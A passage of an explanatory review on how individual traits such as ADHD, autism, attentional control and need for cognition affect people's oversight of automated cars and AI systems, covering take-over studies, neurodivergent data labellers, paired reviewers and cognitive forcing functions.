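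Abilities that help with one part of oversight can hinder another. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues had 118 drivers read a scrolling text in a simulated self-driving car. When the car signalled them to take over, they had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle while faster cars approached from behind. Drivers with better spatial working memory, better hand-eye coordination and more driving experience were more likely to avoid a collision. A statistical model based on such measures correctly predicted the outcome for about 71% of drivers.

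Drivers who did well on tests of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress distractions and stop a response, were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers shut out everything except the text and were then slow to switch back to the road. If that is right, strong concentration can hurt an overseer's performance when it is directed at the wrong thing. It would also be a mistake to assume that poor inhibitory control, which is common in ADHD, is a weakness in every oversight job. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and their experiment was not designed to test it.

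### Letting overseers choose their level of automation

If no single setting suits everyone, a designer could let each overseer choose. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*. They picked 18 students with low scores and 18 with high scores from 303 who completed an attention questionnaire. The students had to tell short flashes and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a program that was right 90% of the time. They could switch at any time between doing the task alone, answering first and then seeing the program's answer, letting the program answer unless they vetoed it, and a mixture that hardly anyone used.

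Students with low attentional control let the program answer for them about 44% of the time, compared with 29% for those with high attentional control. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people with less attentional control prefer more automation, but their evidence is modest because the difference was not statistically significant. When the full group of 303 was asked about an imaginary task, low scorers wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work and high scorers wanted it to do 61.5%.

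Thropp and colleagues then assigned 32 other students to a fixed level. Half answered first and then saw the program's answer, and the other half could only veto the program's answer. These students told targets from non-targets better than those in the earlier experiment, who had chosen their own level. Their average sensitivity was 2.8 for sounds and 1.4 for flashes, compared with 2.2 and 1.1. Thropp and colleagues suggest that managing the options used up attention, or that people didn't recognise when they needed help.

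This is weak evidence against choice. The researchers compared two separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to choose or not. Unlike the averages for the fixed levels, the averages for the students who chose also include answers they gave before seeing the program's. The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that the amount of control people want is not a reliable guide to the amount that helps them. An employer could test each overseer at two or three settings, using planted errors, and assign the setting that worked best. Alternatively, software could adjust its help to the user's momentary trust.

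The program's own sensitivity was about 2.6, but the students who could veto its answers averaged 2.3. On average, their oversight made performance slightly worse than if they had never intervened.

Attentional control made no overall difference to sensitivity in either experiment, but it did affect how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target. In the experiment with fixed levels, students with high attentional control reported a target only when the evidence was about 1.7 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. For students with low attentional control, the ratio was about 1.1. If this difference carries over to checking AI, some people with excellent attention will miss errors because they are reluctant to object.

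### How attention fades

Attention also declines over long periods of monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* describes an experiment in which 30 people watched a film in a driving simulator while the car drove itself for ten minutes, then for an hour, then for another ten minutes. They had to take over at the end of each period, and did so less well after the hour. The last short period helps to separate the effect of a long uninterrupted stretch from that of total time in the simulator. However, the participants weren't supervising the car while they watched, so part of what declined was probably their readiness to stop watching the film.

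*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* explains that the driver of a car with Level 2 automation no longer controls it from moment to moment but must still supervise it, watching the road and intervening when necessary. Many drivers do this badly. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers supervising a car that gave no reminders looked away from the road for up to 40 seconds at a time. These were ordinary samples of drivers, so a designer who assumes an attentive overseer is wrong about many people, and someone with ADHD might differ from them only in degree.

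Sounds may work better than visual alerts for reaching an overseer whose attention has faded. Thropp and colleagues cite evidence that people detect sounds more quickly and accurately than visual signals, and that their performance declines less over time with sounds. A sound can also reach someone who has looked away from the screen. But too many sounds would cause the false-alarm problem again, particularly for people like Dev.

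### Drivers with ADHD

A driver in a Level 2 car watches an automated system and corrects it when it fails, so studies of drivers with ADHD in these cars are the closest thing to a direct test of overseers with ADHD. Ebadi, Helm and colleagues (2021) divided 68 young drivers into two groups, one with many ADHD symptoms and one with few. Each driver completed three simulated scenarios twice, once with Level 2 automation and once driving manually. The researchers measured how well the drivers anticipated hazards (by looking for them before they appeared) and how well they reduced the danger.

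Both groups anticipated hazards less well with automation. Both were also worse at reducing the danger on two measures, but better on a third. Automation affected the two groups differently, and Ebadi and colleagues describe its consequences for different groups of young drivers as "often hard to predict". This suggests that designers can't learn how automation affects drivers with more symptoms by testing only drivers with few, though it doesn't show that drivers with more symptoms are worse supervisors.

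In *Impact of level 2 automation and ADHD symptomatology on young drivers' attention*, Parker, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied where drivers looked while doing a map task on a tablet during a simulated drive. With Level 2 automation, the drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and a larger share of their glances were long. Neither the drivers' glances nor the effect of automation differed significantly between those with many ADHD symptoms and those with few.

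This is the best evidence that people with ADHD symptoms may supervise a car about as well as anyone else, but a non-significant result does not show that the groups performed equally. If Ebadi and colleagues' sample was split evenly, each group had 34 drivers, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A study of that size would usually miss a difference half as large, which could still matter among the weakest performers. The tablet may also have drawn everyone's eyes away so strongly that symptoms could make little difference.

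Glances are also an indirect measure of danger. The National Academies' *Teen Driving Performance Associated with Distraction, ADHD, and Other Risk Factors* used recordings of teenagers driving on real roads and found that those with ADHD tended to look away more often. But according to a summary on the state website Safe Home Alabama, the researchers found no measurable difference between teenagers with and without ADHD in the crash risk linked to looking away. These teenagers were driving rather than supervising a machine, but the finding suggests that a difference in where people look isn't always a difference in safety.

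All of this evidence on automation uses symptom scores, but another set of experiments recruited 156 drivers, some with an ADHD diagnosis and some without. Each driver completed two baseline drives and four experimental ones. The first experiment varied the weather and whether the driver did another task while the car drove itself. When drivers took over in the rain after doing another task, those with ADHD steered less steadily and braked harder than those without it.

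Attentional control matters most when several things compete for attention, which may explain why the difference appeared in difficult conditions. But hard braking can be a late reaction or a decisive one, and unsteady steering is a fault in handling the car that may not reflect a failure to notice the problem.

In the second experiment with these drivers, the most relevant to alarms, the car failed to alert the driver when a hazard was near. The driver had no warning to rely on, like the students whose system missed eight soldiers out of ten. The third experiment varied traffic density, and heavier traffic led to better takeovers and harder braking. In all three experiments, drivers' trust in automation, perception of risk, confidence in their own ability and everyday lapses of attention helped predict how well they drove.

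People with the same diagnosis also differ from each other. In *Objective Level of Alertness and Inhibitory Control Predict Highway Driving Impairment*, Bioulac, Sagaspe and colleagues (2020) examined whether the daytime difficulties of adults with ADHD come from low alertness or from cognitive problems such as poor inhibition. They found that both predicted poor highway driving. An overseer who misses errors because they are sleepy needs different help from one who can't resist switching to another window. Rest or a change of shift might be enough for the sleepy overseer.

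Medication makes the results harder to apply. A French trial sponsored by the carmaker PSA, *Identification of Biomarkers to Predict Driver Take-over Control Quality (ANTIDOTE)*, planned to compare 32 healthy drivers with 16 who had diagnosed attention disorders. The drivers with ADHD had to stop taking stimulants 48 hours beforehand. Stopping medication makes sense for studying ADHD itself, but it would exaggerate the difficulties of people who take medication at work. The trial ended in August 2020 with 32 participants in total, and its registry entry contains no results.

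Simulator results are also uncertain because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody. Drivers may let their attention lapse in ways they would not on a road, and this might most affect people who find it hard to concentrate on unimportant things. Simulator studies could therefore underestimate how well drivers with ADHD supervise automation. They could also overestimate it, because the sessions are short, novel and closely observed, while real supervision goes on for months.

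### From cars to AI agents

Supervising an AI agent resembles supervising an automated car in that the machine is usually right, the person has other things to do, and failures come with little warning. But a driver needs physical skill and has seconds to react to something visible, while someone supervising a programming agent needs to know enough to recognise a mistake, often has minutes or hours, and can reread the work. A lapse of attention is therefore easier to repair, unless the agent has already deleted a database or sent an email. However, a bad line of code is much harder to see than a stationary car.

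Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an agent to complete programming tasks. The agent's code was either correct, wrong in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or wrong but able to pass them all. Participants readily noticed a problem when the checks failed, but when faulty code passed, they often missed the error and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the error, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

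When a set of checks passes bad code, it fails in the same way as an alarm that misses a real problem. Chen and Terrence's result suggests that people with low attentional control would be particularly likely to take passing checks as proof that the code is sound, especially if they were running several agents at once. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, heart activity and mouse movements, but they compared participants by programming experience rather than attention, so this prediction remains untested.

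Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while the programming agent worked. Another said that someone very busy might not realise they were accepting output mindlessly. Others had consciously decided that the task wasn't worth checking. Deliberate and unnoticed lapses look the same in a log file, but only the unnoticed ones are a problem of attention.

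Agents need considerable checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the final results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. That difference is 96 extra reviews per 1,000 tasks, which is a heavy load for an overseer with little attention to spare.

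*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving overseers between tasks and training them to recognise when their attention is flagging. Both ideas seem useful for people with ADHD, though neither is certain to help. Changing tasks breaks up long periods of monitoring, but people with low attentional control tend to find switching harder. An overseer who loses focus after 20 minutes but changes tasks easily would probably benefit, while one who needs a long time to get into each task might do worse. Training may be less useful for some people than an external prompt, because it is hard to notice a lapse while distracted.

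Few researchers have asked people with ADHD about AI at work, and those who have mostly collected opinions. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), some participants thought structured guidance from an AI tool would help them stay on task. Others feared it would be one more distraction, or that less experienced programmers would rely on it too much. One said that what works for one person with ADHD may not work for another. A single engineer with ADHD then used the tool for two weeks.

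*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reports that, after using AI, students with more symptoms of inattention felt greater relief from the frustration of not being able to do their work. This relief could lead students to rely on AI more heavily, or it could leave them with more energy for checking its output. Because the students reported how they felt, the finding doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

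A proper test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could ask adults with and without an ADHD diagnosis to review an agent's work containing planted errors, using a monitoring program set to a low threshold for half the session and a high one for the other half. Participants would take their usual medication. About 64 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference between the groups in the threshold's effect. That is far more than the six or so in each of Chen and Terrence's combinations, but the total of about 128 is smaller than the 156 drivers whom researchers have already recruited to study ADHD and automated cars.

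## Autistic and other neurodivergent people employed to check machines' work

Several employers hire neurodivergent people, most of them autistic, to label data for AI or check its output, because they believe these people do it better than most. If the employers are right, companies that look for a typical overseer are overlooking some of the best candidates. A separate argument is that a mixed team catches more errors than a uniform one, even if nobody on it is unusually good. Both ideas have some support from laboratory experiments, but hardly anyone has tested either on people overseeing AI. Nearly all the evidence concerns autism and may not apply to people with ADHD or dyslexia.

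### What the employers have measured

Enabled Intelligence is an American company that labels images for training AI. In September 2025 it won a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. According to Breaking Defense, the labels will teach AI systems to find targets of interest in those images. In Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, the company's head, Kant, credits neurodivergent people, who make up 60% of its more than 130 employees, with "almost, like, superpowers" in attention to detail and pattern recognition. The contract suggests that the company does good work at an acceptable price, but it doesn't show whether its neurodivergent employees make fewer mistakes than other people.

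Labelling is also not quite oversight, because a labeller supplies the answers a machine will learn from instead of catching its errors. Both jobs require applying the same rule to many similar items, but a labeller often has no AI suggestion to agree with, so automation bias may never arise.

The technology company auticon, most of whose staff are autistic, sells something closer to oversight. Its reviewers can correct or block an AI's outputs before they do harm. auticon's *The Human In The Loop Isn't Optional* is more cautious than Kant. It attributes the reviewers' strengths to selection, training and a supportive workplace, and warns against generalising them to a whole population. The company advises clients to find out their human reviewers' error rate, but doesn't give its own reviewers' rate.

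Sandia National Laboratories' *Neurodiverse Support for National Security AI Initiatives* (2022) gives figures from a three-month pilot for the US Department of Homeland Security, in which 15 autistic annotators and four airport security experts labelled three-dimensional X-ray images. After two months of training, the annotators were 90.3% accurate and the experts 90.0%. The annotators took 40% longer per image (1.68 minutes compared with 1.20).

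Matching experts after two months is impressive, but the pilot included no non-autistic beginners, so perhaps any motivated person would reach 90% with the same training. The contractor that supplied the annotators reported the accuracy figures in slides proposing more such work, and didn't break them down by type of mistake.

The intelligence agency ran its own pilot for autistic analysts. According to Federal Times' *Federal neurodiversity pilot plans to improve the lives of all feds* (2021), candidates spent a week looking for trends in the agency's data, and the agency then chose four for a six-month fellowship. Federal News Network later reported plans to hire four to six more people. McCardell, an analyst in the programme, told CBS News that the job had "changed everything" after almost ten years on disability benefits. That is a good reason to run such a programme, but a handful of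 people chosen for their ability can't show how autistic analysts in general compare with others.

Independent researchers have found little evidence on whether autistic people perform better at work. For *The autism advantage at work*, Bury, Hedley and colleagues (2020) searched nine databases and found only six papers that met their criteria. One was a survey in which employers rated 59 autistic employees higher than 96 others on attention to detail, but more often rated them below standard on flexibility. The survey measured attention to detail with a single question, and the employers knew who was autistic, so some may have reported what they expected to see. Bury and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence for or against an autism advantage.

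### Searching for weapons in luggage

Another of the six papers, *Practice Makes Improvement* (Gonzalez, Martin and colleagues, 2013), reports an experiment that resembles a real checking job. In it, 13 autistic men and 13 non-autistic men of similar age and IQ played airport security screeners. They looked at 320 X-ray images of bags for up to four seconds each and said whether a particular weapon was there. Half the bags contained it. The men received no feedback, and the task took about half an hour.

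| | Autistic men | Non-autistic men |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons found | 71% | 76% |
| Safe bags cleared, first half | 89% | 91% |
| Safe bags cleared, second half | 94% | 89% |
| Average time to find a weapon | 2.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

The main finding is that the autistic men got better at clearing safe bags while the others did not, a large effect by the usual conventions (partial $\eta^2 = 0.22$). The difference between the groups in weapons found was not statistically significant.

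Across both groups, the share of weapons found fell from 79% in the first half to 68% in the second, so the autistic men may have become more reluctant to report a weapon. But their sensitivity, which doesn't depend on that reluctance, stayed almost level, while the non-autistic men's fell by about a quarter. This suggests that the autistic men sustained their attention better, although the non-autistic men started with higher sensitivity and the groups were very small.

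Real screeners hardly ever see a weapon, and people miss many more targets when targets are rare. Someone overseeing a reliable AI faces the same difficulty. Gonzalez and colleagues deliberately avoided this difficulty by putting a weapon in half the bags, so their result may not carry over. *Minimal Differences in Auditory and Visual Oddball Tasks in Autism*, a meta-analysis by Vassall, Quackenbush and Wallace (2025), reports that autistic people performed much like others on tasks that involve responding to an occasional unusual sight or sound.

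The idea that autistic people are unusually good at visual search comes from simpler tasks. In O'Riordan's *Superior visual search in adults with autism* (2004), autistic adults were better than a comparison group at finding a target among similar shapes. *Crowding and visual search in high functioning adults with autism spectrum disorder* (Constable, Solomon and colleagues, 2010) repeated one of O'Riordan's tasks, finding an ellipse among circles, and found no significant difference between the groups in speed or accuracy. Constable and colleagues suggest that age might explain the conflicting results, since their participants were 20 to 58 years old and O'Riordan's were 17 to 27.

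Most newer experiments have also found no autistic advantage in search. Xu, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *Autistic and non-autistic adults differ in search pattern, not search speed*, gave four search tasks to 32 autistic and 40 non-autistic adults and found no significant difference in speed. In Shen, Huang and colleagues' *The Impact of Perceptual Load and Distractors' Perceptual Grouping on Visual Search* (2026), autistic adults were slower.

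Realistic pictures seem to help autistic people even less. In *Not So Fast*, Russell, Luke and colleagues (2019) found that 29 autistic adults searched real-world scenes more slowly and less accurately than 48 non-autistic adults without anxiety, but about as well as 26 non-autistic adults who were anxious. In *Real-World Visual Search in Autistic Individuals*, autistic people found as many people and vehicles as the comparison group but took longer. An overseer can often work slowly, but none of these experiments with realistic images shows autistic people finding more targets than the comparison groups.

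An employer who wants attention to detail could test for it directly. *XRIndex* describes a brief screening test for people who search X-ray images for threats. The test grew out of research that used only the attention-to-detail questions from a questionnaire on autistic traits. In the general population, people who score high on those questions don't necessarily have other autistic traits. Autistic traits as a whole seem to be a poor guide, since *Visual Search Performance Does Not Relate to Autistic Traits* (López Pérez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) found no link between them and visual search among 608 children.

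### Knowing when one is wrong

An overseer who disagrees with an AI has to decide whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's output. They will override good outputs if they overrate their judgement and accept bad ones if they underrate it. It also helps them to know which of their decisions are doubtful, so they can show those to a colleague.

*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (Hartman, Glassman and Hartman, 2025) tested the first kind of self-knowledge. In the study, 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults, nearly all employed, attempted six puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Afterwards, the participants guessed how many puzzles they had solved.

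The non-autistic employees solved 2.7 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 4.5. The autistic employees solved 3.4 and thought they had solved 4.2. Hartman and colleagues calculated an average overestimate of 1.85 puzzles in the non-autistic group and 0.75 in the autistic group, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

About two-thirds of this apparent advantage in self-knowledge arises because the autistic group solved more puzzles, and the other third comes from their lower guesses. Neither the difference in puzzles solved nor the difference in guesses was statistically significant by itself, and the researchers had not matched the groups for cognitive ability. The averages also hide large individual errors, because guesses that were too high cancel out guesses that were too low. Judging by the spread of the results, a typical guess (by root mean square) was wrong by about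 2.2 puzzles out of six in the autistic group and 2.7 in the other.

Hartman and colleagues emphasise that autistic low scorers overestimated themselves less than other low scorers, while autistic high scorers underestimated themselves more. But they found no sign that the gap between the groups depended on how well people scored ($p = 0.78$). The simplest reading is that autistic employees rated themselves lower than others did, relative to their actual scores, at every level of performance. This modesty is useful in a weak overseer because it encourages them to ask for help, but it could lead an excellent one to accept an AI's answer that they were right to doubt.

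Earlier research suggests the opposite. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies, which included 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic participants. The autistic participants were less accurate at judging their own thinking by 0.47 standard deviations. Among adults the gap was 0.27, with a margin of error that included zero.

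None of the adult studies asked people to estimate a total score, so the meta-analysis doesn't directly contradict Hartman and colleagues. Most asked how confident people were in each answer, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know when deciding what to refer. More recently, *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* found that autistic participants were worse at mentally rotating shapes but better at judging when they had got it right. Whether autistic people are better or worse at recognising their own mistakes seems to depend on the task, so an employer has no good reason to expect either of autistic applicants in general.

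Overseers who are confident that something is wrong also need to report it. *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* (Hartman and Hartman, 2024) argues that autistic employees are less easily influenced by colleagues and therefore more likely to act on a problem. York University's *People with autism less likely to succumb to bystander effect* (2023) describes a supporting study, in which autistic employees were more likely to say they would intervene, however many other people were present. But people's statements about what they would do are weak evidence of how they act, and the pressure in this study came from other people rather than from a machine.

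### What a second reviewer adds

The argument for mixed teams doesn't require neurodivergent people to be better checkers. As with the two people who have to confirm a remote identification under the AI Act, what matters is whether they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each catch 70% of an AI's errors, the pair catches 91% when their misses are independent, but still only 70% when they miss the same errors. In general, the share they catch is

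$$P = 1 - \left[m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)\right]$$

where $m$ is the share each reviewer misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches about 80%.

Diversity helps only as far as it makes reviewers' misses less correlated, but it can then make up for a difference in skill. A second reviewer who catches 60% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, would bring the pair's combined catch rate to 88%. A company that tests applicants individually and hires the two highest scorers could therefore end up with a pair that catches fewer errors than a more diverse pair would.

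Some errors are harder for everyone, so even very different people miss the same ones. In the luggage experiment, the men found 88% of the weapons in sparsely packed bags and 59% of those in cluttered bags. Two such men checking the same bags would together find about 91% of the weapons if their misses were otherwise independent, compared with 93% if all the bags had been equally difficult. The loss would be much greater for errors that nearly everyone misses, as is often the case with faulty code that passes its automatic checks.

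It is unknown whether autistic and non-autistic reviewers miss different errors. Xu and colleagues tracked eye movements in moderately difficult searches and found that the autistic adults took in more items at a glance and held their gaze for longer. They seemed to rely more on peripheral vision and less on checking items one by one, which is a hint that they might also overlook different things on a screen.

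The luggage experiment could provide a first test, because all 26 men saw the same bags. Researchers could pair each autistic man with each non-autistic man, count how often both missed the same weapon, and compare the result with pairs from within each group. This would take little work if the data still exist, but with so few men it could detect only a large difference.

Two reviewers are more likely to make the same mistakes if the second sees the first one's verdict, or if both see the AI's suggestion before they check the work. If Hartman and Hartman are right, autistic reviewers might be less swayed by a colleague's verdict, but hiding the verdict is simpler and works for anyone.

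Two reviewers also produce more false alarms than one if either can block an output. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject 19%. A company would have to weigh these false alarms and twice the labour against the extra errors caught.

### Who gets the checking jobs

The belief that autistic people have special talents can hurt the people it is supposed to help. An autistic applicant who isn't especially attentive to detail may disappoint an employer who expected it, and one whose talent is for strategy may get offers only for image-labelling jobs. Attention to detail can also be a problem when time is short. One of the studies that Bury and colleagues reviewed includes a gardener whose perfectionism caused trouble in that situation, and a reviewer with a long queue could have the same trouble.

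Gonzalez and colleagues speculate that detailed work may bore autistic people less quickly, but didn't measure boredom. *In Search of a Good Person-to-Job Fit* cites a survey in which autistic people often worked in jobs below their qualifications, because workplaces with better jobs didn't accommodate their way of communicating. Employers who come to see autistic people as natural checkers could give them the most repetitive jobs in AI and give somebody else the authority to suspend a system. These employers would then be using the supposed strength as a reason not to fix the workplace.

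Olusunle's *How neurodivergent minds could humanize AI governance* calls for independent audit teams led by neurodivergent people and for regulators with a wider range of communication styles. It cites a claim that teams with neurodivergent members are 30% more productive, but that figure is for innovation roles and doesn't measure how well teams catch errors.

A better argument for the proposal, which doesn't depend on special talent, is that neurodivergent people who audit an oversight tool before a hospital buys it can find faults that a team of typical testers might never run into. A person with dyslexia is well placed to notice that a warning is hard to read, and a person with ADHD may discover within an hour that an alarm is easy to ignore.

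## Interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice

An employer who can't find an ideal overseer can instead change the interface, for example by adding a cognitive forcing function. This is a step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's suggestion, such as giving their own answer first. Medicine and aviation have long used similar steps, including checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. In experiments with AI, forcing functions have reduced over-reliance in some tasks but not others. They may also work better for people who enjoy thinking hard, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

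### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) investigated why explanations so rarely stop people from following bad AI advice. They suspected that people avoid the effort of weighing each explanation and instead act on a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people read them critically.

The researchers showed online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, the worker had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one with little carbohydrate.

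There were six versions of the interface. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that listed how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were forcing functions:

- Advice on request: the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the worker clicked a button.
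- Decide first: the worker answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Each worker used two versions with 12 scored meals each, and the AI was wrong about three meals in each version. The researchers recruited 260 people and analysed the results of 199. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only designs that the paper doesn't cover.

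When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its explanation right away followed its suggestion about what to remove 64% of the time. With a forcing function, they followed it 48% of the time, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. Workers without any AI got 49% right on the same meals, so wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy substantially even with a forcing function. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

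Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed (56% with plain explanations and 57% with forcing functions). Workers did better with forcing functions when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, workers chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations ($(0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08)/0.75 = 0.72$) and about 67% of the time with forcing functions. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the forcing functions reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance. For the head scans, that trade-off could still be worthwhile.

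Workers rated the forcing functions as more complex than the plain explanations. Those who trusted or liked a version more also did worse with it when the AI was wrong, which is a problem for designers who rely on user satisfaction.

### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues expected forcing functions to help some people more than others. They used four questions to measure the workers' need for cognition, the disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, and split the workers into two groups at the median score. The table shows how each group chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong. The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because the figures are adjusted averages.

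| Need for cognition | Design | Followed the AI | Chose correctly | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Plain explanation | 77% | 8% | 16% |
| High | Forcing function | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| Low | Plain explanation | 50% | 9% | 38% |
| Low | Forcing function | 37% | 26% | 39% |

The fall in over-reliance was statistically significant for the high scorers but not for the low scorers. The same was true of the rise in fully correct answers, those with both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

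Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a possible intervention-generated inequality, which arises when an intervention helps people who were already better off more than others, widening the gap even if everyone gains. The high scorers were better off to begin with, since they gave fully correct answers for 44% of all meals, compared with 23% for the low scorers.

However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. Its published statistics imply a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the groups' gains in fully correct answers, and about 0.5 for the difference between their reductions in over-reliance. In relative terms, over-reliance fell by about a quarter in both groups. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that need for cognition moderates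 the effect.

Surprisingly, the table also shows that people who enjoy thinking (the high scorers) followed the AI's wrong advice far more often than low scorers did. Even with a forcing function, high scorers followed it 57% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers without one. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, low scorers still chose the wrong ingredient about 43% of the time with plain explanations and 50% with forcing functions, compared with about 15% and 19% for high scorers. Some low scorers may have been rushing through a paid task. Whatever the cause, their main problem was failing to use good advice, and a step designed to make people doubt the AI is a poor remedy for that.

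People who scored high on need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing functions less than plain explanations, while low scorers didn't mind them. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing functions might suit low scorers, who would benefit more and still accept them. But stricter ones could also lead these people to reject even more good advice.

Later experiments differ on how much need for cognition matters. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw the AI's solution but only part of its explanation, which left them to work out the rest. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw no explanation, but more often than people who saw all of it. People with high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. *AI Watchdog*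 (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with low need for cognition.

By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied 288 people judging loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between those with high and low need for cognition. The experiment tested explanations rather than forcing functions, and each person made only eight decisions, so need for cognition may affect how people respond to forcing functions. Even so, the result makes need for cognition look like an unreliable basis for designing an interface.

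### Checking a plan instead of an answer

Before writing a report or a program, an AI often presents a plan so that the user can catch misunderstandings early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

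People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". This suggests that a badly chosen question may be no better than a "Proceed" button at stopping people from accepting faulty plans.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggested the opposite, with people who looked for assumptions having less than half the odds of judging a plan correctly compared with those who clicked "Proceed". It also suggested that people were more accurate on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, although the raw results show the reverse. Since both patterns are reversed, correct judgements may have been coded as incorrect. If so, looking for assumptions did help, but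 the result is hard to use until someone checks.

Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, even though it didn't produce the best results. People in the meal experiment also misjudged which design worked for them.

### What a delay or an extra step might do in ADHD or dyslexia

Buçinca and colleagues reported no results by diagnosis, and their participants who scored low on need for cognition don't represent neurodivergent people, because need for cognition is a motivation. Someone with ADHD may love a hard problem and still lose track of it after a few minutes, and someone with dyslexia may enjoy reasoning but read slowly. The experiment suggests that a design can work on average without working equally well for everyone, which is a reason to test such designs directly with neurodivergent users. Anything else said about these users is inferred from how the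 steps work.

A 30-second wait might stop a person with ADHD from accepting a suggestion on impulse, but they might also switch to another window and forget what they were checking. An overseer who checks 200 items a day would spend 100 minutes waiting. Having the person decide before seeing the AI's advice seems less likely to distract them because they spend the time working, but they have to do the whole task unaided, which removes much of the benefit of having the AI. If advice appears only on request, the person has to remember that it is available and judge when they need it.

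Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people, two of whom described an extra step affecting their attention in different ways. One said that looking for assumptions "made it easier to streamline my focus". Another said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and preferred no extra step. Nothing indicates that either had ADHD. But if people in general vary this much, the same question could help one overseer with ADHD focus and distract another.

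For someone with dyslexia, the amount of text probably matters more than the delay. One of the writing tasks came with 971 words of product reviews and a 521-word draft, before any question about the plan. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A long written explanation takes more effort for a slow reader, so it might help most people check the AI but not help a person with dyslexia. Hearing the explanation read aloud could reduce that effort.

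The timing of a pause also matters. A blank screen for ten seconds delays everyone, but locking the "accept" button for ten seconds while the explanation is visible doesn't delay a person who needs 40 seconds to read it. The lock slows down only the people it is meant to slow down, those who would have accepted without reading.

Repetition may weaken any of these steps. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts. A person with ADHD might start clicking through a familiar prompt sooner than others, though that is a guess too.

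### Matching explanations to traits

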